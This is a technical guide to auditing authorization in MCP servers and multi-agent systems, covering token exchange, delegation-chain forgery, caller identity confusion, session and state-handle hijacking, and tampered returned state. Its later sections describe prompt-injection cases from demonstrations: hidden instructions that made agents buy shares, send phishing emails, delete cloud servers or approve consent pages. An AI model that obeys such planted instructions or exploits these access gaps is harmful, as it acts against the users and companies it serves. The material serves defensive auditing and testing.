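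The support company can't switch this on alone, because the database has its own authorization server, which would have to accept employee tokens from the company's server. The standard permits that but leaves the trust arrangements to the two operators. The IETF draft *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (2026) covers this case, but a reviewer marked its twelfth version "not ready" in May 2026.

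Exchange can also produce tokens that are too broad. A request that lists several scopes and several services is a request for every combination of them. Suppose a server needs to read customer records and send mail. If it requests read and write access to both services at once, it is requesting four permissions when it needs two. Making a separate request for each service avoids this.

### Following a token over three hops

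Suppose the company adds a reporting agent. The support assistant asks it for a summary of a customer's history, the reporting agent calls the MCP server, and the MCP server calls the database. If the assistant simply handed over its own token, the MCP server would see the assistant calling. With an exchange before each call, the tokens look like this:

| Call | Subject | Audience | Current actor | Earlier actors | Scope |
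|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to reporting agent | Employee 17 | Reporting agent | Assistant | None | Read and write |
| Reporting agent to MCP server | Employee 17 | MCP server | Reporting agent | Assistant | Read |
| MCP server to database | Employee 17 | Database | MCP server | Reporting agent, assistant | Read |

Each new token holds the previous actor inside the current one, so the last token contains the whole path. But the database must base its decision only on the main fields and the current actor. Jones and colleagues make the earlier actors "informational only", so the database can log that the reporting agent took part but must not refuse the request for that reason. If the company wants the reporting agent to have only read access, the authorization server has to remove the write permission when it issues the second token, though the standard doesn't require it to remove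 any permissions.

Chhaya's *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (2026) points out that the recorded path can also be false. The authorization server checks the subject token and the actor token separately, and the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same task. Suppose a dishonest reporting agent holds a token for employee 17 and has obtained a credential for the company's refund agent, which has never worked for that employee. If the reporting agent submits both, the server may sign a token stating that the refund agent is acting for employee 17, because each is genuine.

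The standard can't be defended here by saying that nobody should rely on the earlier actors, because the refund agent appears as the *current* actor, which the database is supposed to consider. If the database lets the refund agent change records and the reporting agent only read them, the attacker has gained something. However, the attack needs a dishonest agent that already holds the employee's token and a second agent's credential, which is a serious break-in by itself. Chhaya worked from the text of the standard, with help from two AI models, and reports no attempt on a live server.

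The standard has an optional field, `may_act`, that lists who may act for the subject. An authorization server that enforces it would refuse the refund agent unless the employee's token listed that agent. The server would not detect a listed agent whose credential came from a different task. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, proposes rules for preserving and validating the delegation path across exchanges.

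These weaknesses suggest four tests of an exchange server, all with test accounts:

- Send a valid employee token without proving which client is asking. If the server issues a new token, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.
- Hold a token that permits reading and ask for one that permits writing.
- Combine an employee's token with the credential of an agent that has no part in the task.
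- After an exchange, present the original token to the database. Exchange doesn't normally cancel the original, so only the audience check keeps it out.

The first three requests should fail at the authorization server and the last at the database. If the second succeeds, that isn't always a fault, since an employee may hold permissions that the first token didn't include. But the company should then be able to point to the rule that allowed the request.

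### Narrowing a token without asking the server

Every exchange requires a call to an authorization server. South likes that one server can apply the company's policy and that access is simpler to revoke, but the calls add delay, and the approach suits systems with a central hub. For looser networks of agents, South points to tokens that a holder can restrict without contacting anyone. In *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, Kolhe (2026) argues that chains of agents need this property. Kolhe works on agent security at Okta, which sells identity software, and concedes that no major identity provider supports the two best-known formats, macaroons and Biscuits.

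A macaroon is a token with a list of restrictions and a keyed hash (HMAC) that protects the list. The service that issues it has a secret key K and computes

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a restriction, such as "read only" or "customer 4,012 only", by using the latest hash as the key for the next:

sₙ = HMAC(sₙ₋₁, restriction n)

The holder then passes on only the newest hash. The recipient can add further restrictions but can't remove any, because that would require the earlier hash, which can't be computed from the later one. The service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result. The weakness is that every service that checks a macaroon needs K and so could also forge one. Biscuits use public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to make one.

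*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds a complete system, the Agent Identity Protocol, on Biscuits. A token starts with a signed block that sets limits for everyone in the chain. Each agent that passes the token on adds a signed block that can only tighten them. In one example, the first block allows all tools, a budget of $5.00 and three handovers. The next agent may search and browse with $0.50, and a temporary helper may only search, with $0.10. The helper can add a final block that records the result and its cost. A service that receives the token can check every signature itself.

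Prakash measured how much this costs in time and space:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking a simple token for one call | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Checking a chain with five handovers | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Size of each added block | 340 to 380 bytes |
| Added to an MCP call over HTTP | 0.22 ms for a simple token, 0.18 ms for a chain |
| Added to a two-agent task using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms of 2,749 ms (0.086%) |

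The overhead is clearly small, although all the tests ran on one laptop-class machine and the last figure is an average of only ten runs. But if the language models take 99.9% of the time, a central exchange would hardly be noticed either, which weakens one argument for the protocol. If each call to an authorization server took 50 milliseconds, three calls would add 150 milliseconds, or about 5%, to that two-agent task. Delay alone is a poor reason to abandon central exchange, except for agents that make many quick calls with little model processing in between.

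The security results are weaker than they sound. The protocol rejected all 600 attacks, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each, and repeating the same forged token against the same code adds little evidence. Ordinary signed tokens also stopped four of the six. The other two broke rules that the protocol introduces and ordinary tokens lack: a limit on the number of handovers and a required written reason for each one. The protocol checks only that the reason isn't blank, so an agent could enter one meaningless word. Prakash didn't compare the protocol with a real OAuth system and lists that as future work.

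The nested actor fields in token exchange record the original chain, although Prakash also states that token exchange leaves no record of it. A fairer criticism is that the receiving service has to trust the authorization server to keep that record accurately, as Chhaya's attack shows. In the Agent Identity Protocol, each agent signs its own handover, so one agent can't forge another's step without the other agent's key.

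The protocol has several other gaps. A thief can reuse a copied token until it expires. The first version has no working way to revoke a token and relies on lifetimes under an hour. The token sets a budget limit but doesn't track what agents have spent, so the software that runs them has to. The final block, which contains the result, is the agent's own account of its work unless someone else signs it too.

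Narrowing a token also doesn't stop harmful instructions from coming back up the chain in a reply. In Kolhe's main example, a demonstration, a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news, and the reply contained hidden instructions to buy ten shares. According to Kolhe's article, the financial assistant made the purchase with permissions it was supposed to have. A research agent with a perfectly narrowed token could have sent the same reply, though Kolhe blames a research agent that had inherited the power to trade.

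For the support company, central exchange is the better choice. Its assistant, reporting agent and MCP server can all reach one authorization server, its administrators can change a rule in one place, and its existing software is more likely to support it. Offline narrowing is more suitable where agents belong to different companies that share no authorization server, or where one agent starts hundreds of short-lived helpers. Companies that choose it would have to adopt a format with little support from identity providers and accept that a narrowed token may keep working for a while after someone wants to revoke it.

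## Checking whether stored access is tied to the caller

A program can benefit from a token without ever holding it, if an MCP server stores the token and uses it for whoever calls.

Huang and colleagues use the term "caller identity confusion" for a weakness in which a server runs a tool under an authorization that isn't linked to the caller who triggered it. An attack works only if a legitimate user has already authorized the server and the attacker can send it tool calls. Measures against token theft don't prevent such attacks.

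### Three patterns

| Pattern | What the server checks | What happens when a second person calls |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Nothing | The tool runs |
| One check, reused for everyone | Whether somebody has authorized the server | The tool runs with the first person's access |
| A check bound to the caller | Whether this caller has authorization | The server refuses, or asks the second person to authorize |

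The support company's server uses the third pattern for the mailbox service and the second for the database, where a single approval from the administrator covers all 40 employees.

Huang and colleagues argue that MCP servers are prone to this because a language model sits between the user and the tool, and developers can't rely on a model to pass on the user's identity. That explanation is fair for a local server, which receives no login, but weaker for a remote server that uses MCP's login. With that login, the client software rather than the model attaches the token to every request, as MCP has required since March 2025, so the server can find out which employee is calling. Huang and colleagues blame the implementations, not the protocol.

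### How the detector works

Their detector, MCPAuthChecker, examines a server's source code and then runs the cases that the code leaves open.

1. It finds where a tool call becomes execution. An MCP server receives a tool's name in a message and has to look up the function to run, which developers arrange in many ways. The detector uses CodeQL, a program for querying source code, to recognise seven of them, including servers that build their tool list while running.
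2. It traces the path from each tool to sensitive operations, such as running a command, writing a file, using the network or controlling a device. Along the path it looks for authorization checks and notes when each one happens and whether it depends on the caller.
3. It runs the doubtful cases. If a path contains authorization code but its effect is unclear, the detector starts the server, calls the tool through a proxy and records whether the call succeeds.

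The third stage is necessary because the same check can be safe or unsafe depending on what the server has in memory. For example, a tool might refuse to run unless a variable called `authorized` is true. If all callers share that variable, the first successful login opens the tool to everyone, even though a reviewer would see a check on every path.

Deployment settings can matter just as much. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) describes a flaw in a server that lets agents use Terraform, a program for managing cloud infrastructure. The server cached authenticated connections and used session identifiers to tell users apart. This worked in the default mode, but in stateless mode the underlying library didn't assign unique identifiers, so the server reused one customer's credentials for later customers, whatever credentials they supplied. HashiCorp, the developer, rated the flaw 10 out of 10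 for severity. A reviewer could have read the cache code, seen that it separated users, and missed the problem.

For the third stage, Huang and colleagues describe checking whether a call succeeds under the existing authorization, but not repeating it as a different user. Even a secure server should accept a call from the person who authorized it, so one successful call can't distinguish the second pattern from the third, and an auditor needs two accounts to tell them apart.

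### Error rates

Huang and colleagues tested how well the detector found tools in 100 projects, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript. They also tested its two later steps. Recall is the share of real items that the detector found.

| What it had to find | Recall, Python | Recall, JavaScript/TypeScript | False positives, Python | False positives, JavaScript/TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
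| Tools | 94.08% | 100% | 7.40% | 8.04% |
| Authorization checks | 92.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Sensitive operations | 94% | 96% | 9% | 8% |

The paper's figure of 7.4% for false entries in the Python projects doesn't match its own counts. Those projects had 321 tools, so a recall of 94.08% means that the detector found 302 of them. It listed 338, so 36 entries, or 10.7% of the list, were false.

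A bigger limitation is that these rates measure the detector's individual steps, not its final verdict on a server. If errors at the three steps were independent, the detector would complete all three without a miss for about 82% of Python tools and 86% of the others. Misses can also bias the result in either direction, because a missed authorization check makes a safe server look unsafe, while a missed tool can hide an unsafe one. The table therefore isn't enough to correct the overall result, which would require checking a random sample of verdicts by hand.

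### What 46.4% covers

Huang and colleagues collected 6,137 MCP server projects from public sources and report that 2,846 of them (46.4%) handle authorization insecurely. Their detailed table covers only 5,400 servers, since its rows add up to 2,554 secure servers in addition to the 2,846 insecure ones. The insecure share of those 5,400 is 52.7%.

The paper uses both bases. It reports that 52% of servers for software developers are insecure, which matches the 3,567 such servers in the detailed table, not the 4,025 in the full collection. It doesn't explain the missing 737 servers. The overall insecure share would be 46.4% if all of them were secure and 58.4% if all were insecure. The true share could still lie outside that range because the detector makes mistakes.

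| Class | Servers | Share of 5,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 2,554 | 47.3% |
| No check | 1,279 | 23.7% |
| One check, saved and reused | 242 | 4.5% |
| A check while running that is partial or relies on shared memory | 1,639 | 30.4% |

The three insecure classes add up to 3,160, which is 314 more than 2,846, so some servers appear in more than one. The table doesn't support the abstract's claim that most MCP servers keep relying on an earlier authorization. Even if every server in the last two classes did so and none appeared in both, they would make up 34.8%.

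The class with 242 servers most clearly matches the support company's database connection. The largest class mixes servers that reuse one person's authorization with servers that check some tools and not others, and an auditor would fix those two problems differently. "No check" also covers servers of very different importance, because the detector counts network access as a sensitive operation. A tool that fetches a public weather forecast could be in the same class as one that deletes files.

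Popular projects were no more secure. Of the 66 servers in the table with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, 43 were insecure. Huang and colleagues separately examined 87 MCP projects with that many stars and found eight with authentication flaws that could let attackers run commands remotely. Two of the flaws already had CVE numbers from earlier reports, the developers of a third project had fixed theirs, and the maintainer of a fourth confirmed the problem. This outside confirmation is stronger evidence than the percentages, but it covers only a few projects.

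### What a caller can do with someone else's access

Huang and colleagues give three kinds of case, all from public code:

- Command execution. A server called git-mcp passes a caller's input to the version-control program Git without checking who is calling or what the input contains. Git's settings can name other programs to run, so a caller can get from a Git command to any command that the server's account may run.
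- Browser and desktop control. Two servers let any caller open pages, take screenshots, move the mouse and type. The caller could act on websites where the user has already logged in.
- A chat or cloud account. A Slack server and a server that reports Amazon cloud costs each log in once, at start-up, and use that access for every call. Callers could read and post messages or look up the company's spending, and the outside service would see only a valid credential.

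Only the third case is about stored access. The first two servers don't check callers at all, and git-mcp would be dangerous even if it did, because a hostile document could lead an authorized agent to send the same input. The researchers read code and ran local tests but didn't touch live systems, so the cases show what the code allows, not that anyone has attacked it.

The problem also affects products with many users. In June 2025 the project-management company Asana took its MCP server offline after finding a bug that, according to UpGuard (2025), could have shown one customer's data to users in other accounts. *MCPHunt* (2026) reports that about 1,000 organizations were affected.

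GitHub's official MCP server had a flaw closer to the support company's arrangement. According to *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026), an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the server in one configuration created a single cache with the first user's credentials and never updated it, so later users' queries about repository access ran as that first user. The advisory text that Docker reproduces describes this as the intended configuration for servers with several users.

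### Does a local server need this check?

A local server with only one caller can't mistake one caller for another. Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design* that remote networks can't reach a server that communicates only over standard input and output. HashiCorp found the Terraform problem again in its server for Consul, a tool that helps services on a network find each other. According to *HCSEC-2026-24* (HashiCorp, 2026), the flaw affects only deployments where more than one client can connect.

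The objection applies to much of the 46.4%. Huang and colleagues' collection includes local servers, and their proxy gave every server it tested the same call interface, including servers that normally communicate only with the program that started them. The 2,846 are therefore servers whose code could fail if a second caller appeared, and the study doesn't show how many have a second caller. On a personal computer, a hostile program running under the employee's own account can often read the server's credentials from its settings file anyway, so it would gain little from calling the server.

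But a server can gain callers without any change to its authorization code. The team leader's laptop server has one user today. If colleagues want the weekly reports too, the team leader might put it on a shared office machine and switch it to HTTP, and the static database key would then work for anyone who could connect. Moving it to a hosting platform could expose it further, since Padilla found that common platforms provide a public address without requiring a login. Censys, which scans the internet, counted more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints by May 2026. Even on a shared machine with no open ports, other users may be able to read stored keys, as Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out.

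An auditor can reasonably give a single-user local server a low priority, but should record that it is safe because it has only one caller, which connects over standard input and output. The auditor should also confirm that the server isn't listening on a network port. Anyone who later changes this setup should have to run the two-account test first.

### The two-account test

The auditor needs two test employees, A and B. A may edit customer records, while B may only read them. Each has their own valid token and sends tool calls directly to the MCP server. The server should be a test copy running in the same mode as the live one, since the Terraform flaw appeared in only one mode.

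1. Restart the server, so that its memory holds nothing from earlier callers.
2. As B, try to edit a test customer. The server should refuse.
3. As A, make the same edit. It should succeed.
4. As B, try again. The server should still refuse.
5. Restart the server and reverse the order, with B reading a customer before A edits one. Both should succeed. If A's edit fails, the server may be treating everyone as the first caller.
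6. Put a uniquely worded message in each test mailbox and have A and B search for both messages, taking turns 50 times. Each should find only their own. If the company runs several copies of the server, the calls should reach all of them.

The second and fourth steps together show which pattern the server follows:

| B's edit before A calls | B's edit after A calls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
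| Refused | Refused | The server checks B's own permission |
| Refused | Succeeds | The server reused A's authorization for B |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The tool has no check, or access stored at set-up serves everyone |
| Succeeds | Refused | Something else changed, so repeat the test |

The support company would get the third result if its developers had left the check out of the editing tool. If they had included the check, the company would get the first result, and the auditor should then repeat the second and fourth steps with every tool that changes something.

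The auditor also checks whether the server distinguishes between two programs working for the same person, which can't be tested using two accounts. The auditor logs in as A from both the assistant and a second test client, approves editing only for the assistant, and tries to edit through the test client. Whether the distinction matters depends on the company's rules. An employee may reasonably trust the company's assistant to make changes but not an experimental agent.

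The MCP Security Standard's *MCP-AUTHZ-01 — OAuth Token Delegation* also calls for a test with two users. In addition, it calls for evidence that the server uses each user's own credentials at the service behind it. The support company couldn't provide this evidence for its database.

### Repairs and their costs

The most complete repair is to store a separate outside token for each user. When a call arrives, the server validates the access token, reads the user's identifier and the issuing authorization server from it, and uses the two together to find that user's database token. If there isn't one, the server asks the user to authorize, and it must never fall back on somebody else's token.

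It is easy to choose the wrong lookup key. Huang and colleagues' sample repair compares a stored client identifier with a name the caller supplies, so anyone who knows the right name can pass. The repair also loads its token from one shared file and depends on the `initialize` message that used to open a connection. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, confirms that the July 2026 rules removed that message along with protocol sessions. Developers who used session identifiers as the key have to replace them. The Terraform flaw shows what can happen when a server loses those identifiers and has no other way to tell users apart.

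For the support company, this repair means 40 approvals instead of one, 40 database accounts with the right permissions, and a process for staff who join or leave. It also gives developers more to build. In a blog post on MCP's identity problems, peteski22 (2025) objects that the parts every server would need, including login code, callback addresses, token renewal, secure storage and audit logs, turn a simple server into an identity system. A company can build these parts once, in a gateway that all its servers share, but a fault in the gateway would then affect every connection. Token exchange can also carry the employee's identity to the database, if the database's operator accepts it.

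Some callers run without a user present. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) points out that one server may have to serve both people and unattended jobs, and that some services accept only a static key. A job that produces a nightly report should have its own account with only the permissions it needs, rather than use the token of whichever employee logged in last.

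A service can store a separate token for each user and still expose them. Onyx, an open-source AI platform, did so by copying users' tokens into a shared administrator record. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71424* (2026), any user with basic access could then retrieve another user's token from that record. An auditor should also log in as B and look for A's token in every settings page and reply that B can open, searching for a hash of the token where possible.

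Checking permissions on every call takes less work than issuing separate tokens. Before running a tool, the server looks up whether the employee may use it on the requested record. The support company can add this check without new approvals or help from the database's operator, so it should do this first, as an interim repair if it plans separate tokens. The check belongs in the code that all tool calls pass through, with refusal as the default, because a developer who adds a tool next year may forget to write one. The company must maintain a permission list, and the lookup delays each call. If the server saves the answers for five minutes to reduce that delay, an employee who loses a permission can keep using it for up to five minutes. A bug in the check would still expose every record that the shared token can reach.

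Running a separate server process for each user guards against a different mistake, in which one user's data stays in memory and reaches another user. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) describes such a leak in MCP's official TypeScript library, where clients that shared one server instance could receive each other's responses. Creating a new instance for each connection avoids that leak with little overhead. Full processes give stronger separation but use more memory. If each needed 100 megabytes, 40 would take 4 gigabytes. The first call of the day would also have to wait for a process to start. Sending each employee's calls to the right process requires the same reliable identity check as a shared server would. Separate processes don't help if the company gives them all the same database token.

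## Checking sessions and the identifiers that replace them

An MCP server may store an employee's unfinished work as well as their access. If an employee starts changing a customer's address and the server has to request more information, it must find the same edit when the answer arrives. Until July 2026, it could use a session identifier for this. The protocol now leaves developers to design their own identifiers. In both cases, the auditor tests the assumption that a request comes from the user whose session or task it names.

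### MCP sessions up to November 2025

Under the November 2025 rules, a client began with an `initialize` message, and the server could answer with a session identifier in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header. The client repeated that header in every later request and also had to send its access token, so the identifier only needed to show which stored state to use. Model Context Protocol describes two attacks on servers that relied on the identifier for more than that.

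The first is impersonation:

1. An employee logs in, and the server creates a session.
2. An attacker guesses the session identifier or finds it, for example in a log.
3. The attacker sends a tool call with that identifier.
4. The server doesn't check who is calling and runs the tool as the employee.

The second attack inserts an event into the employee's stream of messages. It needs a server that runs as several copies with a shared queue:

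1. The employee's client connects to copy A and receives a session identifier.
2. The attacker sends an event to copy B with the same identifier.
3. Copy B puts the event in the queue under that identifier.
4. Copy A collects whatever is waiting for the session and sends it to the employee's client.

The attacker doesn't need to see any of the employee's data. The assistant receives the event from a server it trusts, and the event may contain instructions for the model or change which tools the server offers.

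The rules forbid servers from using sessions for authentication and require session identifiers to be unpredictable. They also recommend storing session data under the key `<user_id>:<session_id>`, with the user identifier taken from the verified token. If an attacker presents a stolen session identifier, the server looks up a key that starts with the attacker's own user identifier and finds nothing.

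According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), versions of MCP's own Python library before 1.27.2 found a session by its identifier alone, without checking that the token sent with the request belonged to the session's user. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10. The identifiers were random, so an attacker had to get one from a source such as a log. Vulners' *MCP Ruby SDK* describes a similar flaw in the Ruby library, where a stolen identifier let an attacker take over the victim's event stream.

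The repaired Python library records who created each session and gives anyone else the same 404 error it gives for a session that doesn't exist. It always records the OAuth client, but it records the user only if the server's token-checking code supplies one. All 40 employees at the support company use the same assistant, and so the same OAuth client. If the developers' code leaves out the user, the employees could still open each other's sessions after the upgrade. An auditor who finds version 1.27.2 installed should therefore still test whether one employee can open another's session.

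### The July 2026 design

The version of 28 July 2026 removed the `initialize` exchange and the session header. Here is a customer lookup under the old rules, without the lines that don't matter here:

```
POST /mcp
Authorization: Bearer (employee's token)
Mcp-Session-Id: session-83f1

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_customer",
            "arguments": {"number": 4012}}}
```

And under the new ones:

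```
POST /mcp
Authorization: Bearer (employee's token)
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: find_customer

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_customer",
            "arguments": {"number": 4012},
            "_meta": {
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"}}}
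```

The old call worked only after an `initialize` exchange. It also had to reach the copy of the server that held the session, unless the copies shared a session store. Any copy can answer the new call.

The main reason for the change was scaling. Model Context Protocol presents it as a response to developers who wanted more reliable and scalable servers. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* calls tying each client to one copy of a server a "hard wall" for its cloud services. GitHub eliminated a database write for every `initialize` message and a read for every request, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*.

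*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), which proposes removing sessions, adds that nobody could say how long a session lasted. ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, most desktop programs kept one until the user closed them, and web clients typically started one for each page load. So a half-finished edit could disappear before the next call or turn up in an unrelated conversation. Alexander discusses hijacking as a risk to manage in the new design, not as a reason for the change.

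In the new request, only the token identifies the caller. The client writes the `_meta` field itself, and *The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, warns that a client could use the field to claim to be an administrator. A carelessly written server might accept that claim.

The tool's name now appears in both a header and the body, which creates another risk. A gateway that reads only the header could let through a call labelled `find_customer` whose body names `edit_customer`. The rules require servers to reject such mismatches. An auditor can test for both problems with a read-only test account by adding an invented administrator field to an edit request and then sending the mismatched call.

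### State handles

The support company's server could replace its sessions with state handles. A tool called `start_edit` might return an `edit_id`, which the model passes to `set_address` and `save_edit`. MCP treats the handle as an ordinary string. Alexander notes that many servers already worked this way, since models have long passed GitHub's pull request numbers from one tool to another.

If the server accepts a handle without checking which user it belongs to, one user can act on another's work, as in session hijacking. Suppose employee A pastes part of a conversation into a support ticket, including an `edit_id`. Employee B copies it and calls `save_edit`. B's own token is valid, so the login check passes, and the server saves A's unfinished edit. Model Context Protocol calls this state handle hijacking and recommends the same fix as for sessions, which is to store the edit under both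 the user's identifier and the handle.

Alexander compares handles to the addresses of Google documents. The addresses appear in browser histories and emails, but each document's access list determines who can open it. Alexander also sees an advantage in letting people give handles to colleagues, which conflicts with the official advice to reject a handle from anyone but its owner. A company that wants staff to take over each other's edits should keep a list of permitted users for each edit and check it. Without that check, anyone who had seen the handle could take over the edit.

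A server without a login can't make this check, so anyone who has one of its handles can use it. Alexander recommends giving these handles at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime.

Security researchers disagree about whether visible handles are an improvement. A session identifier travelled in a header that the model never saw, whereas a handle appears among the tool's arguments, so an auditor can follow one edit through the log from `start_edit` to `save_edit` and see whether a second employee used the same handle. Model Context Protocol adds that the model can combine handles from different tools, which hidden session state didn't allow.

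Pik (2026) objects in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* that anything in a conversation can end up in a chat message or a ticket. Pik works for a company that sells security software for agents, and overstates the danger by writing that whoever has the string can gain access. That is true only if the server skips the user check. Pik also describes the old session identifiers as bound to a user, but the Python library's flaw contradicts this.

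Zavodchik and colleagues, of the security company Akamai, make a stronger argument. They accept that the new version ends protocol-level session hijacking, but argue that each developer must now build the protection for stored state. When the Python library had a flaw, one update fixed the session check for every server that installed it and supplied the user's identity. No library update will fix a missing check on `edit_id`, because that check belongs in the support company's own code. Handles therefore make an audit easier but also more necessary, and the auditor has to test every tool that accepts one.

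### State that the client sends back

Some tools need an answer from the user before they can finish. Suppose the support company's editing tool asks the employee to confirm each change. Earlier servers could keep the original request open while they waited. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the new sequence:

1. The client calls the tool.
2. The server ends the request with a question. It can include `requestState`, a string with whatever it needs to continue.
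3. The client puts the question to the employee.
4. The client repeats the original call with the answer and the unchanged string, and any copy of the server can finish the job.

The server has now given its state to a client it doesn't control. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a tool that deletes files. Its state records that the job is at step 1 and lists three files. A hostile client sends back a state with step 2 and a different file, and the server deletes that file as though the user had confirmed the deletion.

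Developers could easily have made this mistake by copying an official example. The May 2026 announcement of the new version showed a `requestState` encoded in base64, which anyone can reverse. The string decodes to a step number and three file names. The final specification's example refers to an encrypted, tamper-protected value instead.

| Protection for returned state | Status in the July 2026 rules |
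|---|---|
| Detect any alteration | Mandatory if the state affects authorization, access to data or business logic |
| Accept it only from the same user | Recommended |
| Accept it only for a short time | Recommended |
| Accept it only with the original call and arguments | Recommended |
| Accept it only once | Mandatory if the operation must not happen twice |

Model Context Protocol's *request_state* describes how the Python library applies the first four by default. The library encrypts the state, makes it expire after ten minutes, and ties it to the user, tool, arguments and server. If the token-checking code supplies no user, the link to the user has the same weakness as the repaired session check. The library also doesn't stop a client from using the same state twice, so developers have to add a check for this where reuse matters.

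Even perfect protection of the state doesn't prove that a person confirmed anything, because the client also supplies the answer, and a hostile client can send "yes" without asking anyone. Confirmation helps guard against a model's mistakes when the client is honest. The server has to check separately that the employee is allowed to edit that customer's record.

### Testing handles and returned state

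The auditor needs two test employees, A and B, who both have permission to edit customer records. If B could only read them, the server might refuse B's request for lack of permission, and the auditor could mistake that for a check on the handle. Both should use the same assistant, because a server may distinguish between clients but not between the people using them. A should first complete one edit normally to show that the tools work.

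| Test | Result to expect |
|---|---|
| A starts an edit, and B sends its handle to every tool that accepts one | The same reply as for an invented handle |
| A saves one edit, cancels another and lets a third expire, then tries to use all three handles | The server refuses |
| B calls any tool that lists open edits | Only B's edits appear |
| A creates 20 edits in a row and compares the handles | No counter, date or name |
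| A alters the returned state | The server refuses, and the record doesn't change |
| A returns the original state with a different customer number in the call | The server refuses |
| B returns A's state with an otherwise identical call | The server refuses |
| A returns the same state twice | The operation happens once, if a repeat would do harm |

Before altering the state, the auditor should try to decode it. If it contains readable text, the auditor changes the customer number and re-encodes the state. Changing a random character isn't enough in that case, since the server might reject the state only because the text no longer makes sense. If the state is encrypted, changing one character is a fair test.

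A server can also reject state that nobody has altered. By default, each running copy of a Python server creates its own key, so one copy rejects state from another. The caller gets the same error message for every failure, but the server logs the reason. If an auditor expects the log to show a user mismatch and instead finds "unknown key", they have found a configuration fault and haven't yet tested the user check. Running the tests on a single copy avoids this.

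The last test matters more since July 2026, because the new rules no longer let a client resume a response after the connection breaks. The client has to send the call again as a new request. InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) lists retries and protection against repeated operations among the jobs that now belong to other layers. If the support company's server had already sent an email when the connection broke, a retry could send it twice. The auditor can cut the connection just after a test email leaves and count how many arrive.

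### Servers that still use sessions

The July release removed sessions without a phase-out period. A server that hasn't migrated keeps using an older version, and clients that can handle both versions use whichever one the server supports. Libraries that support several versions also keep their session code for the older ones, so a migrated server may still accept old-style calls, which an attacker can choose to make.

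To check, the auditor sends an `initialize` message that asks for the November 2025 version. If the reply contains a session identifier, these tests apply:

- Send A's session identifier without any token. Bright Security's *MCP Session ID as Authentication* describes servers that accept this, which makes the identifier a login in itself.
- Send A's session identifier with B's token.
- Have A log in again, then present the old identifier with B's token.
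- If the server runs as several copies, have B send a harmless event for A's session to a different copy.

The auditor should watch both clients during these tests, because in the older of the Python library's two HTTP transports, the reply to B's request went to A, and B would have seen nothing unusual. If none of the company's clients needs that transport, switching it off removes the problem.

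It is hard to say how many servers have migrated. Before the change, Alexander used a language model to classify 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. The model classified 90.0% as never referring to the session identifier in their own code, and only 3.7% as using it for their own purposes, such as stored state, routing or login data. Most developers therefore had little to rewrite. The 90% were not necessarily safe from hijacking, because the Python flaw was in the library and could affect a server that never mentioned sessions in its own code.

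GitHub and Cloudflare moved to the stateless version of MCP within days of its release or earlier. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August. That figure does not show what share of servers have migrated, so an auditor has to check each server on the company's own list.

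### Agents in a logged-in browser

None of these protections applies when an agent works through an employee's own browser. A browser agent shows the current page to a model, which decides what to click, type or open next. Websites recognise the employee by the cookies in the browser, so the agent can use every account the employee is logged in to. If a support employee installed one, it could open the mailbox, the customer database and the payroll site, even though nobody had approved its use of payroll. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) points out that some personal agents also sign in with passwords saved in their own browser.

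Under the same-origin policy, browsers normally stop a script on one website from reading another website's pages. The policy doesn't stop an agent from reading one page and then acting on another. In an example from *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarize a billing update. The page contains instructions for the agent to open a consent page on a different site and choose the positive option. The consent page can't protect the user if the agent approves it for them.

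At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on browser agents from five companies. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, hidden instructions in calendar invitations, emails or posts made Claude's browser extension send phishing emails and made Gemini in Chrome delete cloud servers. Google fixed all the flaws Zenity reported, while the other companies left some unfixed. The demonstrations were staged, so they don't show how often such attacks would happen.

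Isolation reduces what an agent can reach. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends a separate browser profile with only the accounts that the task needs and no unlocked password manager. In the support employee's case, the agent would lose access to the payroll site. The handbook also warns that an incognito window doesn't isolate the agent if its extension and the logins are still available there.

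A clean profile also helps against hostile browser extensions. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* describes BragJack, an attack in which researchers used an extension to send commands directly to the agents in five products. They had Perplexity's Comet browser summarise the last five emails in a test account and send the summary to another address. The attack works only if the user has installed the hostile extension, so a profile without other extensions would prevent it.

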